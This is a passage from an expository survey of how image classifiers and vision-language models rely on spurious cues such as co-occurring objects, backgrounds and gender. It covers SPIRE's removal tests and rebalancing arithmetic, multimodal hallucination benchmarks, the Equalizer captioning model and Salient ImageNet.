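| Dog | Sheep | 1% | 3% | 2.05 |
| Tennis racket | Person | 54% | 99% | 1.83 |
| Bird | Sheep | 1% | 1% | 1.00 |
| Toothbrush | Person | 54% | 54% | 0.99 |
| Tie | Cat | 4% | 1% | 0.34 |

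All seven pairs are among the 29. People are no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in the rest of COCO, yet the classifier's answer about the toothbrush often depends on the person. Perhaps this is because a toothbrush is small and thin, while a hand raised to an open mouth is easy to see. The clue to a toothbrush would then be the pose rather than the mere presence of a person, and a count of categories doesn't record pose.

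Classifiers sometimes seem to ignore a shortcut that their training data offers. Plumb and colleagues took 13 pairs of objects and built training sets of 2,000 photographs for each pair. Half of the photographs in a set contained the main object and half contained the second one, but how often the two appeared together varied between sets. At the highest setting, 97.5% of the photographs with the second object also contained the main one, so the second object was an excellent shortcut. For 5 of the 13 pairs, the resulting classifiers lost little or no accuracy on test photographs where the shortcut no longer worked. They had apparently learned to recognize the main object itself, probably because it was easy enough.

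These accuracy figures provide a separate check on the removal test in this experiment, and the two generally matched on which pairs the classifiers relied on.

An audit of the training data alone would therefore raise false alarms about some pairs and miss others. It can still suggest which pairs to test, because most of the published examples have a lift well above 1, and a frequent pairing can lead a classifier to learn a shortcut, though it doesn't always.

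### Cats as evidence against ties

Ties and cats are negatively associated in COCO. Cats appear in about 1% of its photographs with ties but 4% of its photographs overall, and the classifier seems to have learned that a cat makes a tie less likely. It may fail to detect the tie in a photograph of a cat wearing a bow tie until someone covers the cat in the image.

Most heatmap tables can't show this. The cat would have low saliency in a Grad-CAM heatmap for "tie". Hinns and Martens' segment tables ignore signs, so in them the cat would look like evidence for a tie.

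Removal can find negative associations, but not easily, because it needs photographs that contain both objects. The stronger the negative association in the dataset, the fewer such photographs there are, and the search excluded any pair with fewer than 25. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that SPIRE may therefore miss some negative associations. Pasting cats into photographs that contain only a tie, much as Doulfoukar and colleagues pasted balls into emotional scenes, would supply the missing photographs.

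### Rebalancing the training photographs

SPIRE repairs a classifier by adding edited photographs to its training set until the second object no longer predicts the main one. If it reused the photographs from the test, with rackets visible and people behind grey boxes, every grey box would come with a racket, and the classifier could learn that grey boxes mean rackets.

Plumb and colleagues avoid this by editing in several directions at once. Suppose a training set has 200 photographs, half of them with a racket and half with a person, and 90% of the people have a racket. There are 90 photographs with both objects, 10 with each object alone and 90 with neither. With $p=0.9$ for the share of people who have a racket, SPIRE makes each of four kinds of edit to this fraction of the photographs in the large groups:

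$$\frac{2p-1}{2p}=\frac{0.8}{1.8}\approx 0.44$$

That is 40 photographs out of 90 for each kind of edit:

- From the photographs with both objects, 40 copies lose the person and 40 lose the racket.
- From the photographs with neither, 40 copies gain a racket and 40 gain a person.

The racket-only and person-only groups each grow from 10 to 10 + 40 + 40 = 90 photographs. The original photographs stay in the set, so all four groups now have 90, and the presence of a person doesn't predict whether there is a racket. Half of the 80 photographs with grey boxes contain a racket, and so do half of the 80 with pasted objects, so the traces of editing don't predict the racket either.

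QCEC, an earlier method, removes one of the two objects at random wherever it can. From the same 200 photographs, it produces a set with 90 images of both objects, 55 of only a person, 55 of only a racket and 110 of neither. Rackets then appear in 62% of the images with people and 33% of those without, so the presence of a person still helps predict a racket.

SPIRE's own arithmetic works less well for negative associations. If only 10% of the people have a racket, the small groups are the photographs with both objects and those with neither. SPIRE fills the first group by pasting in objects, so every photograph it adds there contains a racket. It fills the second by covering objects with a grey box, so none of those photographs contains a racket. This balances the objects, but a grey box now perfectly predicts that there is no racket.

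Real datasets are also lopsided, since only about 3% of COCO's photographs contain a tennis racket. Making all four groups equal would require enormous numbers of edited pictures, so Plumb and colleagues settle for making rackets equally common with and without people. They add the same number, $\delta$, of racket-only and person-only photographs, both made from photographs with the two objects together. For the frequencies in the first table, $\delta$ must satisfy:

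$$\frac{297}{297+5{,}103+\delta}=\frac{3+\delta}{3+4{,}597+\delta}$$

The answer is about 252. Adding 504 edited photographs to 10,000 raises the share of photographs without people that contain a racket from less than 0.1% to 5.3%, the same as for photographs with people.

### How well the repair worked

Plumb and colleagues repaired all 29 associations in the COCO classifier by retraining its last layer. They measured average precision, which is 100 when a classifier ranks every photograph with the object above every photograph without it. On COCO's usual mix of photographs, the average over all categories fell from 64.1 to 63.7. When they weighted the groups so that the second object was no longer informative, the average for the 29 pairs rose from 46.2 to 47.3, and 21 of the pairs improved.

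The differences between groups also shrank. The advantage in finding the main object when the second one was present fell by an average of 14%, and the corresponding difference in false alarms fell by 28%, so most of the reliance evidently remained. A smaller difference is not always an improvement, because a classifier can also reduce the difference by getting worse at the easy photographs. The rise in average precision suggests that this was not the main effect here.

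Without further training, the repaired classifier also improved from 38.9 to 41.3 on UnRel, a collection of objects in unusual arrangements. It gained only 0.4 points on SpatialSense, a similar collection.

The repair worked much better for runways. Plumb and colleagues used COCO's captions to train a classifier to tell runways from streets, with 1,134 photographs of runways and 12,543 of streets. Removing the aeroplanes from a runway photograph changed the classifier's answer 50.7% of the time. Editing one object can't turn a runway into a street, so they covered the aeroplanes in photographs that had them and pasted aeroplanes into the rest. Average precision rose from 48.9 to 83.2 with the groups balanced, but fell from 95.0 to 92.8 on the usual mix.

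This success is a little surprising, because most grey boxes in the new training set were on runways, so the boxes themselves indicated the correct label. The classifier may have learned to use them too, but that would not help it classify unedited test photographs.

SPIRE doesn't always need outlines drawn by hand. For skin photographs in which coloured stickers had become a clue to the diagnosis, Plumb and colleagues clustered small patches by colour and labelled the clusters that looked like stickers. This method found 87% of the stickers and almost nothing else. The repair raised average precision, measured with the groups of photographs balanced, from 71.0 to 76.4. However, malignant lesions with stickers were so rare that this evaluation, unlike the others, had to include edited photographs.

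### Do grey boxes make the test unfair?

Like other methods that cover parts of a picture, SPIRE is open to the usual objection that the classifier might change its answer because a grey rectangle looks strange rather than because the person is gone.

Covering the second object with a grey box changed the classifier's answer only 10.0% of the time on average over all the pairs in the search, with a median of 7.7%. But the boxes differ in size. A tennis player fills much more of a photograph than a distant sheep, and the box around the player may leave the racket surrounded by grey. A fairer baseline would be an equally large box elsewhere in the same photograph, like the control regions that Jaheen filled in on the mammograms.

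The accuracy figures for rackets are less open to the objection because they come from unedited photographs. But photographs of rackets without people also differ in other ways. The racket may be hanging on a wall or sticking out of a bag, which could make it harder to recognize even if the classifier doesn't rely on people. Covering the person with a grey box keeps the rest of the scene the same but makes the picture unnatural. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, agreement between them is better evidence than either result alone. Plumb and colleagues found that the two methods generally agreed for the 29 pairs.

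There are few natural photographs, however. Plumb and colleagues added pictures from Google Images wherever a group was too small, so that each had at least 30. If the racket-only group had 30, the margin of error on 41.2% would be about plus or minus 18 percentage points. The upper end of that range, about 59%, is still well below 86.6%.

Another option is to fill the hole with a plausible background, known as in-painting, though the software may paint in whatever usually belongs in such a scene. For repairing one pair of objects, bottles and people, the two methods gave nearly the same accuracy with the groups balanced, 70.4% with grey boxes and 70.2% with in-painting. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) ran a broader check on models that describe pictures in words. It repeated its object removals with a very different in-painting program, and its main findings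 did not change.

### Object cues in multimodal models

ResNet18 is a small network from the mid-2010s, trained on a modest collection of labelled photographs. Multimodal models, which take a picture and a written question, are trained on far larger and more varied collections but still make some of the same errors.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) applied the same four groups to five such models. For each object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 things that often appear nearby. For each of these things, an open-vocabulary detector, OWLv2, ranked natural photographs by its confidence that the thing was present. Hosseini and colleagues asked the models whether the object was present in the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking, and kept the thing that made the largest difference to the answers. These are the averages for COCO's categories.

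| Model | Finds the object, with cue | Finds the object, without cue | False "yes", with cue | False "yes", without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Keeping only the strongest cue exaggerates the differences. Suppose a model finds an object in 85% of photographs whatever else they contain, and 20 cues are tested with 100 photographs at each end of the ranking. The largest of the 20 differences would still average about 9 percentage points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues report that the real differences exceed those from random rankings, so the cues do matter, but their typical effect is smaller than the table suggests. The differences in false reports are more convincing,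 because for an object that a model falsely reports 2% of the time, the largest difference expected by chance would be only about 4 points.

In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to SPIRE's. They took COCO photographs of objects that often occur together, replaced one object with something unlikely, and asked models whether the other was present. For example, they might replace a person on skis with a bear and ask whether there are skis. Accuracy on the remaining object fell for all nine models, with drops ranging from 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 8.1 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

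These drops are much smaller than the 63% for rackets, but rackets and people were among the strongest of some 2,700 pairs, so the average of 10.0% is a better comparison. Even that average counts changes in both directions, which partly cancel out in an accuracy figure. Some of the drop may also come from damage to the skis, since Xu and colleagues widened the repainted area. They discarded poor images by hand to limit this.

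Unedited photographs can also test negative associations. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) show GPT-5 missing a large train in an office and reporting a ball on a baseball field that has none. In a pilot study, they kept the photographs and correct answers the same but asked about present objects that clashed with the scene or absent objects that suited it. GPT-5's F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false reports, fell from 100 to about 61, compared with about 50 for guessing.

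The pilot had only 50 questions of each kind, and the new objects may have been harder to see. On the full benchmark of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6. Object size explains only part of the difficulty, since GPT-5 found 94% of large objects on an older benchmark with ordinary questions but 84% on this one.

In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) erased one of two objects that commonly go together, such as the wheels under a skateboard, and then asked models about the erased object. Qwen3.5-27B answered 48.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-VL-32B 64.5%. Many of the questions were leading. In one, the models had to say what the wheels are made of, and "There are no wheels" was the last of four options, so some errors come from accepting the question's premise.

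In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a more neutral question and tested the newest models. They removed an essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar, from each of 452 photographs and asked whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. In October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered "not visible" for 70.1% of the edited photographs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 54.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 46.9%. All nine models answered at least 94% of the questions about the original photographs correctly, so they could recognize the parts when they were present. People were right about 97.6% of the edited photographs, but this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used the same people's answers to decide which pictures needed further editing.

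This is the strongest evidence that current models report what an image would usually contain rather than what it shows. But it concerns parts of one object, and a bicycle implies a handlebar much more strongly than a racket implies a player. Whether the 2026 models would fail to detect a racket without a player remains to be tested.

Luo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal values of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and it separated edited from original photographs better than the model's own answers did. The internal values might therefore encode the missing part even when the model's answers don't reflect it. But values from far away worked as well as values from around the missing part, so the classifier may have picked up traces of the editing. If models can detect such traces, a changed answer in a removal test might be due to the traces rather than the object's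 absence.

The detectors did no better than the models. OWLv2 detected the part in 85.8% of the original photographs and still detected it in 74.1% of the edited ones, where it was missing. False detections are therefore a real risk, and they are one suspected cause of the odd plants in the EmoCAM table. The problem is probably milder for whole objects. When Hosseini and colleagues had people check OWLv2's detections on COCO, the checkers agreed with 93% of them.

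Telling a multimodal model about a shortcut can reduce some errors but increase others. When Hosseini and colleagues named the strongest cue in their question to Qwen2-VL, the model's false reports in photographs with the cue fell from 9.5% to 4.8%. But the model also missed more objects in photographs without the cue, where its success rate fell from 91.9% to 88.9%.

Retraining helps more but can lower general performance. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns from GPT-4o's errors on visual questions. About a third involve objects that usually appear together, such as ski poles that make a person out walking look like a skier. After training on artificial pictures of some patterns, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on patterns left out of that training, but its general performance fell by 14%. Yang and colleagues suggest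 that models' ordinary performance depends partly on such shortcuts. The runway classifier's small loss on the usual mix of photographs fits that explanation.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a repair that uses the four groups differently. One version trains a model to keep recognizing objects in photographs without the cue, and to stop reporting them in photographs that show only the cue. It reduced false reports on several benchmarks. But it leaves out photographs that contain both, so the object is absent from every training photograph that shows the cue. A model could learn that when a person is present, no racket is present, replacing a positive association with a negative one. SPIRE avoids this problem by stopping when the two objects are independent. One could check for overcorrection by measuring a model's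 accuracy on the photographs that contain both.

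## Doctors, snowboarders and faces: associations with gender

A classifier that relies on seeing a player to recognize a tennis racket makes mistakes about rackets. When the label describes a person, the same kind of shortcut can make a classifier treat people differently because of their gender. Three studies looked for such shortcuts by comparing heatmaps with the parts of a picture that show people or their features. Heat on a person's face was a warning sign in the oldest study, but in the second the researchers wanted the heat to be on the person.

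### Doctors and nurses from an image search

Selvaraju and colleagues included a small bias experiment in their Grad-CAM paper. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the same search engine but scored only 82% on the test pictures.

The heatmaps fell on faces and hairstyles, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per job the same, and retrained the network. It then scored 90% on what they call a more balanced test set. In their examples, the new heatmaps highlight a white coat and stethoscope on a doctor and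 short sleeves on a nurse.

The two scores are hard to compare because they may come from different test sets. A rule that used only gender would score about 85% on pictures as skewed as the search results, but 50% on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. Separate accuracies for male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses would show how much the retraining helped. The heatmaps are also ambiguous, since a highlighted head could mean the network was responding to a surgical cap. The pattern of errors is better evidence that the network had learned a stereotype. Counting the men and women in the 500 pictures would have revealed the skew without heatmaps, but someone had to think of checking gender first, and the heatmaps prompted that.

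*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, a 2020 follow-up, tried to measure bias with such heatmaps. It compared several scores based on Grad-CAM with the difference in accuracy between groups. One score greatly overestimated the bias of an unbiased doctor and nurse classifier when the heatmaps were imperfect.

### Captions that took gender from the surroundings

A captioning model writes a sentence about a photograph one word at a time. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied how such models choose between "man" and "woman". The COCO photographs they used showed about three men for every woman, and the models exaggerated some of the patterns in the human captions. Among captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40% of those written by humans used a male word, compared with 81% of those written by an ordinary captioning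 model.

To make the model use the person instead of the surroundings, Burns and colleagues added two penalties to its training. For the first, they covered each person, filling the outline with the picture's average colour. The model then had no proper evidence of gender, so they penalized any difference between the probabilities of the two words:

$$C=\big|\,p(\text{woman}\mid I')-p(\text{man}\mid I')\,\big|$$

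Here $I'$ is the covered picture. The second penalty applies to the original picture $I$. If it shows a woman, the penalty is:

$$F=\frac{p(\text{man}\mid I)}{p(\text{woman}\mid I)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With probabilities of 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person", the penalty is only 0.4, so the model can keep "person" as an option. Burns and colleagues gave the first penalty ten times the weight of the second and called the result the Equalizer. The table shows how often each model wrote the right gender, the wrong gender, or no gendered word.

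| Model | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 47.7% | 33.8% | 18.5% | 75.9% | 4.4% | 19.7% |
| Equalizer | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

The Equalizer avoids gendered words more often, which accounts for some but not most of the improvement. When the ordinary model used a gendered word for a woman, it was wrong 42% of the time, compared with 18% for the Equalizer. For men, this error rate rose from 5% to 7%. In photographs with umbrellas, which appear more often with women, the overall error rate fell from 30% to 18%. In photographs with snowboards, it rose slightly, from 7.3% to 8.1%, probably because always writing "man" works well when nearly all the snowboarders are men.

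Showing the model equal numbers of men and women barely helped, although a similar remedy seemed to work for doctors and nurses. Gender was correlated with the label in the doctor and nurse data, but here it is correlated with nearby objects, so a dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still have more of one gender with umbrellas.

To check the evidence behind each word, Burns and colleagues computed a Grad-CAM heatmap for "man" or "woman" and recorded whether its hottest point fell inside the person's outline. The point fell inside in 37.0% of pictures for the ordinary model and 47.5% for the Equalizer, compared with 21.0% for a random point. With occlusion heatmaps, the figures were 42.8% and 53.7%. Some misses may have landed just outside the outline, because the Grad-CAM grid had only 8 by 8 cells. Still, the improvement is moderate for a model trained specifically to base these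 words on the person.

When the hottest point missed the person, they counted which object it hit and divided each object's count by the number of pictures containing that object. This corrects for how common each object is, a correction missing from the emotion table. Umbrellas, benches and suitcases were hit more often for "woman", and trucks, sofas and pizzas for "man". The average difference between the genders fell from 0.12 with the ordinary model to 0.08 with the Equalizer.

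A removal test suggests that much of the problem remained. With people covered, the Equalizer still wrote male words about twice as often as female ones, compared with more than 3.45 times as often for the models without either penalty. Gender cues in the surroundings are hard to remove. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) reports that a classifier can guess a hidden person's gender better than chance, even on a dataset it did not train on. A covered person also leaves a silhouette, which may show long hair or a skirt.

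The heatmap check also covers only one word of the caption. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, blanked out the gendered words in captions and trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from the rest. Their bias score is 25 if the remaining words give no clue, and higher if the classifier guesses well and confidently. Human captions scored 39.5, captions from a comparable model without the penalties scored 46.7, and the Equalizer's captions scored 51.3. Hirota and colleagues found that the Equalizer tends to add words strongly associated with the gender it has predicted, even for things not in the picture. A heatmap for "woman" could therefore fall on the woman while the rest of the caption became more stereotyped.

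### Scoring the overlap between heatmaps

Checking only the hottest point ignores the rest of the heatmap. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, compare whole maps instead. They divide each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1, and compute:

$$B(M_1,M_2)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\hat M_1(i,j)\,\hat M_2(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\hat M_1(i,j)+\hat M_2(i,j)}{2}\right)^2}$$

Here $\hat M_1$ and $\hat M_2$ are the rescaled maps. The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. The mask score is the average result over all pictures when one map is a heatmap and the other is the outline of a feature such as the nose. The heatmap score is the same average when both maps are heatmaps, for two labels on the same picture. An invented example treats each part of a portrait as one cell.

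| Heatmap | Hair | Eyes | Nose | Mouth | Elsewhere | Score against "Male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Male" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| "Blond hair" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| "Wavy hair" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.62 |

For "Blond hair", the products in the numerator add up to 0.22 and the squares in the denominator to 0.275, so the score is 0.22 / 0.275 = 0.80. Scores tend to be higher than ordinary intersection over union would give. For example, two evenly hot patches of the same size that share half their area score 0.67 rather than 0.33.

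Serianni and colleagues first tried the score on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They trained networks on sets in which between 50% and 100% of the birds had the matching background. As that share rose to 100%, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 81% to 21%, and the overlap between the heatmap and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Accuracy therefore fell by about three quarters and the overlap by less than half, although they describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional. The score falls as the bias grows, but it doesn't measure how much harm the bias does.

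The score is also easy to raise artificially. *SegDebias* (2025) used a simplified version of it to evaluate a method that neutralizes everything in a picture except the target region. The score rose markedly, as expected when there is little else to highlight.

### Blond hair and wavy hair

The main study used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels, including "Male", "Blond hair" and "Wearing lipstick". The "Male" label records how annotators classified a face, not how the person identifies. Serianni and colleagues trained 20 copies of a ResNet-50 network on the 30,000 portraits that come with outlines of the facial features. They adapted Grad-CAM so that when the network classified a person as not blond, the heatmap showed the evidence for that classification.

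They compared each label's heatmap with the heatmap for "Male" and measured how strongly the network's predictions for the two labels were correlated. The correlations below are absolute values, so 1 means that one prediction determines the other and 0 means no relation.

| Label | Correlation with "Male" | Heatmap score against "Male" |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Moustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
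| Wavy hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Blond hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |

Labels more strongly correlated with "Male" generally had heatmaps more similar to the one for "Male", but blond and wavy hair are an exception. Wavy hair is slightly more correlated with "Male", yet the heatmap for blond hair is more similar, mainly because it has more heat around the eyes.

To find out why, Serianni and colleagues trained networks on selections of portraits in which the correlation between hair and "Male" ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. The heatmap score for wavy hair fell as the correlation weakened, but the score for blond hair didn't change. They suggest that something CelebA doesn't label connects blond hair with gender, so balancing the numbers of blond men and women would not remove the connection. This would matter to many researchers because blond hair and "Male" are a standard pair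 for testing methods that reduce bias.

The networks might highlight the eyes simply because pale eyebrows are a good sign of naturally blond hair. Eyebrows are also one of the main areas that the networks highlighted for "Male", so the two heatmaps would overlap regardless of how the two labels correlate in the training set. It is also unclear which kind of hair is the exception, because wavy hair lies below the general trend on the chart of all 40 labels. The networks predict wavy hair less well, and CelebA's annotators labelled it inconsistently, which may have made its heatmaps less informative.

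Heatmaps for two labels can highlight the same place even when a network uses different features for each. Eyeglasses have a high heatmap score although their correlation with "Male" is low. When Serianni and colleagues trained networks to predict "Male" using only people with glasses, the heatmaps highlighted the mouth instead. They concluded that the original networks had used the glasses for one label and the eyes for the other. The same problem arises in *BiasMap* (2025), which measures overlap between gender and professions in image generators, because "doctor" and "woman" refer to the same figure in a picture of one doctor.

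*BiasFlow* (2026) points out that low correlation between labels doesn't guarantee separate features either. When it trained networks to recognize blond hair while suppressing information about "Male", several other facial attributes also became harder to read from the networks' internal values. A direct test of the blond hair result would replace a woman's face with a man's under the same hair. If the "Blond hair" score dropped, the network would be relying on gender.

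### Plausible associations that are unfair to use

The link between women and nursing also exists outside the search results, though it is weaker there, so it is neither implausible nor spurious. Using it to label an individual is still unfair. In the search results, women made up 93% of the nurses and 22% of the doctors, a ratio of about 4. Men made up 78% of the doctors and 7% of the nurses, a ratio of about 11. A classifier that combined gender with clothing in the statistically best way would label a woman "doctor" only if her clothing favoured that label by more than 4 to 1. It would label a man "doctor" unless his clothing favoured "nurse" by more than 11 to 1.

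This classifier would make fewer errors on similar pictures than one that ignored gender. Most of its errors would be on female doctors and male nurses, because most other people in their jobs are of the other gender. A reader who sees "face" in a table of highlighted objects for "nurse" has no reason to object, since nurses have faces and most are women.

Whether an association is acceptable depends on the label's purpose. A classifier can properly use a person's appearance to predict "woman", but the face is poor evidence that someone is a nurse. Burns and colleagues accept clothing as evidence of gender because it lies inside the person's outline, but warn that relying on dresses may be inappropriate in some applications. Human descriptions are not a reliable guide either, because annotators sometimes call a snowboarder a man when the gear hides all evidence of gender.

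The moustache label is a milder case. For people labelled "not Male", the moustache heatmap almost matched the "Male" heatmap, with a score of 0.94, compared with about 0.83 for men. The networks apparently ruled out a moustache partly by recognizing a woman. This inference is nearly always right, but it could fail for a woman with a moustache.

### Judging by accuracy or by evidence

One way to judge fairness is to compare accuracy across groups. The harm comes from wrong labels, and counting them requires no agreement about which parts of a picture are legitimate evidence. Comparing accuracy also avoids the weaknesses of heatmaps. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) points out that Grad-CAM can highlight places a network did not use, because it averages the gradients over each feature map. If a map's gradient is 1 at the coat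 and 0 at the face, Grad-CAM uses the average, 0.5, in both places, so any response at the face produces heat there. This could affect the doctor and nurse heatmaps, but it shouldn't affect those for CelebA, because ResNet-50 averages each map before using it, which makes the gradient the same everywhere.

The comparison has to be between groups because overall accuracy can hide a failure, as with the tennis rackets. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reports that CelebA's test set has 180 blond men and 9,767 women who aren't blond. A classifier could get every blond man wrong and its accuracy on these two groups combined would fall by less than 2 percentage points.

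This approach also lacks data for small groups. With 180 people, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Serianni and colleagues left out any group that made up less than 1% of their test set, which probably excluded men with lipstick. For lipstick, their networks were fairly accurate on the worst remaining group, but the heatmaps spread over the eyes, nose and hair much as they did for "Male". This suggests that the networks may have associated lipstick with gender, which the accuracy figures couldn't show.

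The test pictures can also distort comparisons between groups. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to guess a person's gender from only a list of the objects in the picture, and it was right 76% of the time on a COCO benchmark balanced by gender. They then asked multimodal models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and measured the difference in "yes" answers between men and women. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed this difference by an average of 20% for one model, LLaVA-OneVision. When the original difference is small, even a slight change is a large percentage of it. But altering the brightness, which is barely related to gender in most of the benchmarks, had much less effect, so some of what looks like a response to gender is a response to objects.

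The argument for judging a classifier by the evidence it uses is that equal results can come from unequal treatment. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, notes that two models with identical patterns of predictions can apply entirely different criteria to different groups. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) found that training for equal outcomes led models to favour disadvantaged groups, which offset the preference for other groups in the data. Similarly, a doctor and nurse classifier could equalize its errors while still using gender, by requiring less evidence to label a woman "doctor". Its errors could become unequal again in a hospital with a different mix of staff, which would be less likely if it used only coats and stethoscopes.

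Heatmaps are a weak way to examine what a classifier relies on, but edited pictures can test it directly. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) describes counterfactual fairness, which requires a prediction to stay the same when only a protected attribute such as gender changes. For doctors and nurses, one could swap the heads of a man and a woman in identical white coats and measure how much the scores change. This test doesn't require many pictures of male nurses, and it measures unequal treatment even when both labels stay correct. Someone still has to decide what counts as changing only gender, since hairstyle, jewellery and the cut of a uniform can all indicate gender.

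## ImageNet classes and their backgrounds

Someone has to name a cue, such as gender, tennis players or watermarks, before testing for it. That is difficult for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training photographs each. Naming twelve segments per class, as in the Chihuahua charts, would require 12,000 names, and no detector's category list was made for cues such as graffiti on a freight car or twigs around a bird. Two research groups therefore started with patterns that a network already responded to, and then had people judge what those patterns were.

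### Asking people about neurons

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, started from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 network, which has 2,048 neurons. A class's score is a weighted sum of these neurons' values, so each neuron's average contribution is easy to calculate:

$$\mathrm{IV}_{i,j}=\bar r_j(i)\times w_{i,j}$$

Here $\bar r_j(i)$ is the average value of neuron $j$ over the training pictures that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the neuron's weight for that class. A neuron with an average value of 2 and a weight of 0.6 adds 1.2 to the score on average. Singla and Feizi kept the five neurons with the largest contributions for each class.

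Neurons in ordinary networks are often hard to interpret, so Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained network, one trained on pictures altered slightly to fool it. Neurons in such "robust" networks tend to respond to things a person can recognize.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw two panels. One gave the class's name, a definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs. The other showed the five pictures that most activated a neuron, heatmaps of where it responded, and altered copies of the pictures that exaggerated whatever activated it. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers two things. In one picture, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy exaggerated the wires.

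Five workers judged whether each neuron's pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority vote decided. A pattern on the main object counted as a core feature, and any other pattern counted as spurious.

Singla and Feizi then extended these marks to more pictures without further labelling. For each class and neuron, they took the 65 pictures of the class that activated the neuron most and used the neuron's heatmap in each as a rough outline of the feature. As a check, they had workers compare the five pictures with the strongest response to the five with the weakest. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets.

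This first version covered 232 classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended it to all 1,000. Of the 5,000 pairs of class and neuron, five per class, 4,370 were core and 630 spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. A stricter check, using the top 260 pictures instead of 65, confirmed 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, so the automatic outlines are less reliable for surroundings than for objects.

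The figure of 357 classes is probably too low, because it comes from examining only five neurons for each class. In the first version, spurious features were more common among the fourth- and fifth-ranked neurons than among those ranked higher, so examining more neurons would probably uncover more spurious features.

"Spurious" here also means only that the workers judged a feature not to be part of the object, whether or not the pairing holds outside ImageNet. In the first version, the classes with five spurious features were "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". A space bar nearly always has other keys above it, so the keys are a reliable cue, like the row of sockets in a kitchen. The 630 pairs are therefore a list of contextual cues, only some of which would fail on other photographs. One neuron, which probably responds to mountains, counts as spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and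 "marmot" but as core for "valley" and "volcano". Singla and colleagues mention a useful spurious feature, the flame of a match, which can be so bright that it hides the matchstick.

### Adding noise to the object or its surroundings

The workers' marks don't establish that a classifier relies on a feature. To test this, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the feature's region and measured how far accuracy fell:

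$$x'=x+\sigma\,(z\odot m)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $z$ is random noise, and $m$ is the neuron's heatmap, with values from 0 to 1. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each pixel's noise by its heatmap value. The noise strength $\sigma$ was 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At this level a person can still recognize everything in the picture. Singla and Feizi preferred noise to black patches, which are often criticized for making a picture look unnatural.

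An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the pictures in the class "drake", a male duck. Adding noise to any one of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any one of the core features, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Part of the difference could arise because noise on the water may cover much of the picture, while noise on the head leaves the rest of the bird clean. But the trend was similar when Singla and Feizi compared features that received similar total amounts of noise.

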